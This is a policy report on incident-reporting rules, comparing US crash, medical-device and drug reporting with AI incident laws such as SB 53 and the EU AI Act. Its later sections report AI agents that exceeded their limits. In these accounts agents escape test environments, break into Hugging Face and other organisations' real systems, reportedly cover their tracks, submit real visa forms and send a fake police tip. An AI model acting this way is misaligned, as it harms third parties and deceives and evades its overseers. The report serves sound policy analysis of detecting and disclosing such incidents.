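In the US, carmakers and robotaxi operators must report certain crashes to the government, and makers of medical devices and drugs must report certain injuries. The rules differ most in what makes a report due. An involvement trigger requires a report because the system was in use, while a harm trigger requires one because a specified harm occurred, and usually leaves someone to judge whether the product had a part in it. Amazon said an AI tool was present in its December outage but wasn't the cause. That answer could excuse a company from reporting under a rule that depends on such a judgment, but an involvement trigger would require a report because the tool was present.

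### How the Standing General Order works

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued its Standing General Order on automated driving in 2021. Its older "early warning" rules missed many of the crashes it wanted to know about, because manufacturers had to report a death only if someone outside the company alleged a defect. A family that assumes the driver fell asleep has no reason to allege a software defect, so NHTSA might never learn of the crash. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), which argues for keeping the order, reports under the older rules also arrive only quarterly and don't identify cars with automation.

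The order covers two kinds of system. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed, but the driver must stay attentive. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. The current text is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. Whether a report is due then depends on the outcome:

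| Outcome of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, or an inflated airbag | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report for this alone | Within 5 days |
| Only property damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month, with an exception for some minor damage |

Because of the 30-second window, a company must still report a crash if the driver grabs the wheel a second before impact and the software switches off. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts too. The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts.

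The company doesn't have to decide whether its software did anything wrong. Causation matters only if its car touched nothing. The crash then counts only if the car contributed, or is alleged to have contributed, to someone else's collision.

The grocer's software changes show why the order bases reporting on both use and a list of outcomes. If the grocer had to report every use of AI, it would file 5,000 reports, nearly all about changes that worked. If it had to report only the failures in which its reviewers named AI, it would file 40. If it had to report every failure of an AI-assisted change, it would file all 100, provided it could tell which changes were AI-assisted.

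The car reports are fairly cheap. NHTSA expects roughly 110 companies to file about 9,100 new reports a year. It estimates that each report takes two hours of labour, costing about $250, and that the whole industry spends $2.4 million a year, including updates.

The 2025 amendment loosened the order somewhat. Companies previously had to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update within ten days. They also had to report a driver-assistance crash if a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA concluded that the one-day deadline kept companies' staff on call at weekends, although its own follow-up often began several days later. In May 2026, after considering 14 public comments, it decided to leave the order unchanged.

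Two smaller changes removed checks on honesty. Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report, so a company can leave out a crash without submitting a false statement. If a car's manufacturer and its operator both know of a crash, usually only one has to report it. NHTSA says duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion, but a second report can reveal what the first left out.

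### Unequal data, late reports and redactions

A company can report only the crashes it hears about. If its cars transmit crash data, it may know within minutes. Otherwise it may have to wait for a complaint or a lawyer's letter. Two carmakers with the same number of crashes can therefore report very different totals while both obey the order. The reports also don't include how many miles people drove with the software on.

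Even a company with connected cars can miss crashes or report them late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports came several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

In September, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists about 120 possibly late reports. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain each delay, and also asked about crashes that customers had told Tesla about but that Tesla might never have reported. The letter doesn't find that Tesla broke the rules. In March 2026, in a separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (a driver-assistance system), NHTSA noted that the company had described limits in how it stored and labelled crash data.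 The agency believes these limits could have led to underreporting for part of the period it was studying.

The public also sees less than NHTSA does. A company can ask the agency to keep three parts of a report confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two reports in which Tesla redacted all three. In October 2025, one Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane in Florida and another in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both Tesla drivers died. The public versions show that driver assistance was engaged and that the cars were stationary. A reader would look in the narrative to find out whether each car stopped because of a software fault or because the software correctly detected that the driver wasn't responding.

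Tesla asked NHTSA to keep parts of its answers to the inquiry confidential forever. In the *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla's lawyer argues that competitors could use those parts to improve their own software and investigations, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. The first argument is reasonable for a description of how the software works, but weaker for a plain account of why a car stopped.

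But a company can't redact whether the system was engaged, so AI involvement becomes public even if the explanation stays confidential. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026. Four were fatal, and the public hadn't connected any of those four to the software. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports another death in which the filing revealed the software's involvement. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more. None of these filings shows that the software was at fault, and a record month could reflect more driving with the software on. But without the order, outsiders would probably have taken these for ordinary crashes.

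Companies also make mistakes in what they disclose. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, some companies misclassified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

### What Cruise left out in October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless car, and fled. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, also hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

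Cruise began telling regulators about the crash the next day, so the involvement trigger worked. But it told journalists about the other driver and its own car's braking, but not about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3. Staff intended to play the full video and let the officials see the dragging for themselves. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also omitted it.

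California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen footage only up to the car's first stop, had learned of the dragging from another agency, and had received the full video on October 13. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the whole video at their first meeting. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licensed the company's passenger service, didn't receive the full video until more than two weeks after the crash. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and a hostile attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish that anyone had intended to deceive them.

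The consequences came over the next 14 months:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | The DMV and the commission suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| November and December 2023 | Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff |
| June 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay the commission $112,500 |
| September 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports |
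| November 2024 | Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business |

The three payments add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost roughly $700 million in the third quarter of 2023, or about as much as the payments every seven hours. The fines by themselves would hardly have deterred it. Losing its permits cost it far more, because it could no longer carry passengers in its main market.

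It isn't possible to say how much of that loss resulted from the concealment. The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise might have lost its permit for dragging a person even if it had described everything on the first day. General Motors said it left the business because of growing competition and the cost of expanding.

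Cruise was also unusually likely to be caught, because a rescue crew had freed a badly injured woman from under the car and the car's cameras had recorded the event. In the model of a company's decision to name AI, *q*, the chance of exposure, was high. *C*, the cost of exposure, was also high, because two agencies could stop the business from operating. The grocer needs no permit to use a coding assistant, and nobody outside the company would have seen the assistant write the bug. Cruise is therefore strong evidence that concealment can ruin a licensed company whose failures happen in public, but weak evidence about software firms.

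### Medical devices: someone has to suspect the product

A medical device manufacturer generally has 30 days to report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report a device-related death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and usually report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

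The threshold is low, since "may have" is enough, and a report isn't an admission of fault. But someone first has to connect the injury with the device, and a surgeon who damages an artery may think his own hand slipped. A manufacturer also doesn't have to report an event if a medically qualified person reasonably concludes that the device played no part. Even a report that attributes the injury to the device may not mention its software, let alone whether that software used AI.

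In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* showed how little outsiders can learn from these reports. Its main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. The system had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In the roughly four years after, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other problems, and at least ten people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were.

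That is about nine times as many reports per year. But the reports don't show how many operations used TruDi in each period, and lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report more.

Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed. Acclarent denies this and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system "was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Integra meant the first point as a criticism of the reports, but it nearly defines an involvement report. Still, the reports may not establish AI involvement, because a TruDi system can be in use without its AI feature playing any part in the operation.

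Other manufacturers gave similar replies:

- **Medtronic:** At least 16 reports claimed that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal event, that no patient had come to harm, and that some incidents came from the display of data, not the AI. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each.
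- **Samsung Medison:** One report alleged that its prenatal ultrasound software, Sonio Detect, attached the wrong labels to parts of a fetus. The company said the report didn't indicate a safety issue and that the FDA hadn't asked it to do anything.

Reuters matched the FDA's reports with a list of 1,357 AI-equipped devices, which the agency says is incomplete, and found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Neither number measures AI's part in the failures. The larger one may include broken cables on machines that contain AI, and the smaller one leaves out any failure that a nurse described only by its effect on the patient. Recording whether the AI feature was running, as car reports do with engagement status, would narrow the range without asking anyone to assign blame.

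### Drugs: measuring what goes unreported

The drug rules show that a good reporting trigger isn't enough if it applies to the wrong people. In the US, a drug company must report a serious and unexpected event in someone who took its product within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. This is close to an involvement trigger. But the company learns of most events from doctors and patients, who generally have no duty to report and are unlikely to do so unless they suspect the drug.

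For their 2006 review, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for drug reactions more thoroughly than the normal reporting system does, for example by going through patients' records. They compared the reactions found in these studies with those people had reported. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

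This range matters when correcting for missing reports. If a regulator has 60 reports of a reaction, the true number would be about 1,000 at the median rate, 330 at the lower end of the range and 3,000 at the upper end. Serious reactions often went unreported too. In some studies of general practice, the median underreporting rate was 80% for serious reactions, compared with 95% for all reactions, but in several hospital studies it was still 95% for serious ones.

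Newer estimates for vaccines are lower but vary widely. Miller and colleagues (2020) compared US reports with the number of cases expected from studies of large sets of medical records. The reporting system captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. For Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, it captured between 12% and 64%.

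Researchers have made similar estimates for other kinds of event. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US, and Tesla, in the notes to its own safety statistics, cites NHTSA's estimates for car crashes:

| Event | Share that nobody reports |
|---|---|
| Wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft | About 9% |
| Car crashes with injuries (reports to police) | 32% |
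| Car crashes with only property damage (reports to police) | 60% |
| Two serious reactions to vaccines | 24% to 88% |
| Drug reactions in general | 94% (median) |

The methods differ, so the exact gaps between the rows mean little, but the order makes sense because some events are easier to recognize than others. When a goose hits an engine, the crew usually notices the collision at once. A patient's rash could come from the drug, the disease or a new soap, so a doctor has to suspect the drug before there is anything to report.

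A legal duty can't explain the difference, because wildlife reporting in the US is mostly voluntary. Wildlife strikes are also easy to report candidly because the airline didn't create the hazard. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared industries and concluded that voluntary reporting in health care misses incidents and produces data that are hard to compare. It recommends combining mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public.

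### What would raise reporting for AI

Most AI failures currently resemble drug side effects, which people report only if they suspect the drug. An engineer has to suspect the coding assistant before she mentions it, and she may have good reasons not to. A reporting trigger based on a fact that software can record, such as whether an agent issued a command, would remove the need for suspicion.

The car rule can't simply be copied for software, because a driving error usually causes a crash within seconds, while a bug can take months to cause a failure. If the grocer's assistant writes a bug in March and the checkout fails in June, the assistant won't have been "engaged" in the 30 seconds before the failure. For code, the reporting requirement would have to depend on who or what wrote the part that failed, and the company would need to keep that information for as long as the code was in use.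 As AI comes to write most code, nearly every software failure would have to be reported, and knowing that AI was involved would reveal little. To be useful, reports would then need details such as the model and its permissions.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that vague or sweeping reporting duties can discourage people from taking part or swamp the system with poor data. Like Jeanmarie of the Future Society, they would at first require reports only for severe events. A rule triggered by an AI system's involvement is less vague, since a log can show whether the system was running, but it brings in even more reports unless lawmakers add a list of serious outcomes, as NHTSA did. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to make such thresholds adjustable, since any particular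 value may become outdated as the technology changes.

Reporting also improves when more than one party can see the failure. At least ten systems besides the main one supplied reports of wildlife collisions, and air traffic staff added information to another 7% of the reports that someone else had already filed. In the Cruise case, one agency knew something that another didn't. After the fatal Key Largo crash, the victims' lawyers got Tesla's missing data from the car itself. A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers may hold the only copy of the evidence, in which case a false report can match everything an outsider can check.

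Regulators also need staff to check for late or missing reports. NHTSA noticed Tesla's late reports because each one gave the date of the crash, and it could then ask about customer complaints that had no matching report. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in one of the agency's units had left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The US health department says the FDA applies the same standards as before and is still recruiting.

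The law allows large penalties for failing to report. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series. If each late report counted as a separate violation, 120 reports that were each six weeks late would reach that maximum. But Cruise settled with the agency for about 1% of that maximum after leaving out the most important fact about a crash that nearly killed someone.

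## AI incident reporting rules and the events of 2026

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that US law imposes no broad duty on companies to disclose dangerous behaviour by their AI unless it has already caused concrete harm. A bill in Congress would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", but it was still a proposal in mid-September 2026. The reporting duties written specifically for AI come from three US states and the European Union, and they apply mostly to the companies that build the most powerful models.

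### What the state laws count as an incident

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier" developers, which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, a number that only the largest training runs reach. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three laws require reports of "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. There are four kinds:

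1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true. This means that a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
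4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the fourth trigger can apply before anyone is hurt, and it requires the developer to judge whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown.

Lawmakers in California and New York had considered broader definitions. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a report if a model acted on its own in a way no user had requested, or if important safety controls failed, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of a disaster. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar list in June 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it into line with the law California had enacted.

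A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The state keeps individual reports out of public records and will publish only anonymized totals, once a year from 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

### What the EU requires

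The EU has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, and for the general-purpose models on which many products run.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident", meaning one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report as soon as they establish that their system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than a final deadline. Because the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems, Article 73 should have little practical effect before December 2027.

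Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the act classifies as carrying "systemic risk", must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list of harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, though Article 55 still applies to it.

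| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery. If death or serious injury is imminent, 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
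| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | In practice, with the high-risk rules: December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for products |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Providers of the most capable models to the European Commission's AI Office | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2, 2025, with fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

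The code's deadlines start from the day a company learns that its model was involved, and the company can analyze the causes in a later report. Signatories must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Leaving the causes for later suits AI failures because a company can establish involvement from a log within hours but may need months to give an honest account of the cause.

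### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed a serious breach and said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents had left a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, apparently without instructions to do so. The public already knew about the breach and AI's part in it, so OpenAI only had to decide whether to say the AI was its own.

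Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against the three states' shared definition. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, which rules out the first three categories. The breach most resembles the second, since SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, but the damage would have had to exceed $1 billion.

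The fourth category has three conditions:

- **Deception:** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide this. Investigators later reportedly found that they had tried to cover their tracks.
- **Not a test of deception:** OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability in a closed environment, not trying to provoke an attack on a real company. This condition is probably met.
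- **Higher catastrophic risk:** Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest to satisfy, because a breach with little damage is a long way from one that kills 50 people.

California officials said the breach didn't meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called this gap a mistake. SB 1047 might have covered the breach, since its listed events included agents acting on their own. Even then, OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk of a disaster had demonstrably grown.

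Arnold and Llerena object to requiring a report only once it is clear that a model was deceptive or that the risk has grown, because officials often need the report to find that out. They also doubt that a report would have been very informative. Officials couldn't learn from a date and a summary how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

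OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event much better than anything in the state laws. But GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation of such an incident, or require developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to Chen (2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), the company wanted the law amended to "expand safeguards". A company that has already disclosed a breach has some reason to want such a law. Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting is voluntary, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

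### What other developers then found

Two days after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic began searching its records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, told the affected organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the access.

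This data is unusually good because it includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. About one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. Anthropic says it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, which shows how one company's disclosure can lead another to find its own failures.

Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. In July it said the events were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a problem with the model's own behaviour. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, the models had internet access that their instructions said they lacked, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Amazon had similarly blamed a faulty configuration for its December outage. But Anthropic also published the models' part in the events, including that one had continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real.

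In a follow-up on September 9, Anthropic named two recurring alignment problems. The models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The configuration error was still a cause, but it no longer looked like the main lesson. Anthropic also gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, an initial eight weeks to conduct an outside review. If Anthropic had been allowed only one report, written within days, that report would have mainly emphasized the configuration error.

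Other cases came out over the following weeks. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain the case. In September OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), Google, Meta and other companies also said that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organizations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes over the summer. This is a guess, but it suggests that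 the developers didn't know how many incidents they had.

### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more cases, found during a review of its testing and internal use. Two of them involved government websites. In one, a model had instructions to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy didn't load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it 20 times, as Hoefer describes. In the other, a model trying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and sent in a tip, posing as someone who might know about a killing.

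| | Visa forms | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One in May, 19 in August | July 18 |
| Anthropic detects it | Late September | September 28 |
| Anthropic tells the agency | October 8 | October 7 |
| Anthropic publishes a report | October 9 | October 9 |

Neither incident did much damage. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police unit that checks tips. But the Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026)).

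Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip. It didn't know about the tip for the first 72 days, then took nine more to notify them. California's deadline of 15 days after discovery would have allowed those nine days, but New York's 72-hour deadline would not. Neither would have shortened the first 72 days, because a deadline that starts at discovery can make a company report faster but doesn't make it look for incidents. In any case, the tip hurt nobody, so it almost certainly wasn't a critical safety incident in either state.

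The police learned of the tip only because Anthropic told them, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The chance of exposure, *q* in the model of a company's decision to name AI, was therefore close to zero, and the model would predict that Anthropic would stay silent. Anthropic may have disclosed the cases on principle. It may also have thought exposure was more likely than it looked, since several employees must have known and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its competitors' disclosures had probably also made its own less damaging.

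Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) presents the cases as things Claude did. The company didn't blame its testers, and it told reporters it was changing the model's training. Its report says the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and leaves out some details and the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The number of visa forms came from a State Department official. Without the agencies' statements, readers would have known that a model had submitted a "sensitive form", but probably not how many times.

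### The White House's demand for immediate reports

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force set up that autumn, responded the same day. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Its statement said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional" (printed in full in Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

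Read literally, the statement sets an involvement trigger with no threshold. A chatbot's wrong answer about a refund would count as an incident involving a model, and no company could report every such error. The statement doesn't define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or cite a law that gives the task force power to demand reports. Curi and colleagues note that it also doesn't specify any consequences for companies that fail to comply. Its force probably depends on how much a company has to fear from displeasing the White House.

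At its first formal meeting, in mid-October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government.

The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is much more precise but voluntary. It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions without being instructed to, and these compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator had imposed. An event can qualify even if no outsiders are affected. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

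The Hugging Face breach and the visa forms would almost certainly count. The federal definition of a near miss is also broader than the AI Incident Database's, which usually requires something outside the system to have prevented the harm. Under the federal definition, a company could report an agent that its own safeguards stopped before it caused harm.

The word "instructed" could still cause disputes. Anthropic's models broke into three organizations during exercises in which they were instructed to break into a computer, with no limits on where to look. A company could argue that such a model did what it was told, and that whoever connected it to the internet was at fault. The agencies seem to have anticipated part of this argument, because their examples of control incidents include an agent that exploits a "misconfiguration introduced by human error". An agent's action therefore still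 counts as an AI incident when a person's mistake made it possible.

One of the ten practices is to collect, keep and analyze evidence. Hoefer writes that the guidance asks companies to reconstruct what their agents did, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, analyze root causes and write a report afterwards. Three other practices cover notifying the affected parties, the government and the public. The guidance also creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. A company that followed all of this guidance would produce the records that outsiders lacked after Amazon's outages, along with the candid documents that its lawyers may have advised against.

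### The case for narrow thresholds

The best argument for a narrow law may be that it can pass. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later, and New York's act became law only after its definition had narrowed. A state can widen a definition once it has an office that receives reports and companies that are used to filing them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will matter elsewhere in the US and abroad.

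A narrow threshold also limits how many reports officials must read. If there were thousands of escapes over the summer, a state emergency office with few AI specialists might have had to read thousands of reports under a broader threshold, most of them about harmless events, and could have missed the important one. Writing the reports is less of a burden. The US road safety agency estimates that a crash report costs roughly $250, and at that price 1,000 reports would cost the industry about $250,000. An AI incident probably takes longer to describe than a crash, but frontier developers could easily afford even ten times that price.

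A broader duty could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because the more kinds of event a company must report, the more trouble it can avoid by not monitoring its tests. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it checked 141,006 runs, and a developer that checked none would have had nothing to report. To address this, Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for companies' risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting by skipping them, and letting companies combine and anonymize some reports.

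Finally, short deadlines can distract engineers who are still trying to stop an incident. Arnold and Llerena would let companies send a simple notice first and details later. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could wait for a periodic report.

These are good reasons to keep reports short and deadlines flexible, but weaker reasons to require reports only after deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governments would learn of most disasters on that scale without a report. The laws also require very little from a company that does have to report, so a threshold suited to a major investigation triggers only a short form. Arnold and Llerena favor brief reports for a broad range of events and detailed ones for a few. GovAI also wants reporting duties to include near misses. A narrow threshold should at least be clear, but the fourth category isn't, because experts could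 disagree for months about whether a model was "deceptive".

### Why the AWS interruption falls outside the rules

Even a much lower threshold would leave out most of the failures that ordinary businesses have with AI, because the state laws apply only to companies that train frontier models. Amazon's December 2025 interruption, in which an AI coding agent reportedly deleted a live system, is a useful test. Most of these rules started later, but suppose that all of them had been in force:

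| Rule | Would Amazon have had to report it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the similar state laws | No. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nobody has suggested that the agent deceived its developer |
| EU, Article 73 | No. A coding agent isn't usually a high-risk system |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Almost certainly not. A cost-tracking tool isn't critical infrastructure, and nobody has reported any other serious harm |
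| US securities rules | No, unless it was a cybersecurity incident that mattered to Amazon's investors. Companies then have four business days |
| State data breach laws | No, unless it exposed personal information, which nobody has alleged |
| The White House's statement | Unclear, because it doesn't define an incident |
| The federal agencies' guidance | No, because it is voluntary |

The federal definition of a control incident comes closest to covering the event. If the agent deleted the system on its own initiative, it took a significant action that nobody had instructed and arguably exceeded the limits of its task. Amazon's explanation, that an employee's role had overly broad permissions, wouldn't exclude the event, because the definition allows for human error in the configuration. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organizations that train or test advanced agents, but say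 the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. Amazon could therefore have reported the event under this guidance without conceding that AI was the root cause.

The rules cover the online grocer even less. It has never trained a model, so no state law would require it to report anything its AI did, even if a customer died. Suppose its AI leaves the nut warning off a cake in Spain, and a customer ends up in hospital. The system isn't high-risk, so Article 73 doesn't apply. If it runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models, the model's developer may have to report serious harm to the customer's health, but only once it learns that its model was involved. The code asks developers to make it easy for customers to tell them about such incidents, but the grocer has no duty to tell them, so the developer may never find out.

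Once the postponed rules start, deployers of high-risk systems, such as hospitals and employers, will have to tell the provider and the authorities immediately when they identify a serious incident. But, as with the US rules on medical devices, somebody first has to suspect that the product played a part.

Rules for outages in general would cover more deployers. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires cloud providers and many other companies to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident, and to send a final report within about a month that includes the likely root cause. This applies whether or not AI was involved, so a company can't avoid reporting by blaming an employee. But the directive doesn't require companies to say whether AI was involved. If a large outage happened the same way as the one in December, a company could give the root cause as "misconfigured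 access controls", and the regulator would have no reason to ask which tool had been using that access.

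## Making disclosure pay: protection, penalties and outside detection

Where no law requires a company to name AI, or nobody can check whether it has, its choice depends largely on what it expects to lose. Reformers can try to change any of the three numbers in the earlier invented example: the cost of naming AI (*D*, $10 million), the cost of being exposed after staying silent (*C*, $40 million) and the chance of exposure (*q*, 0.1).

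| Change | Cost of naming AI | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $4 million | Silence |
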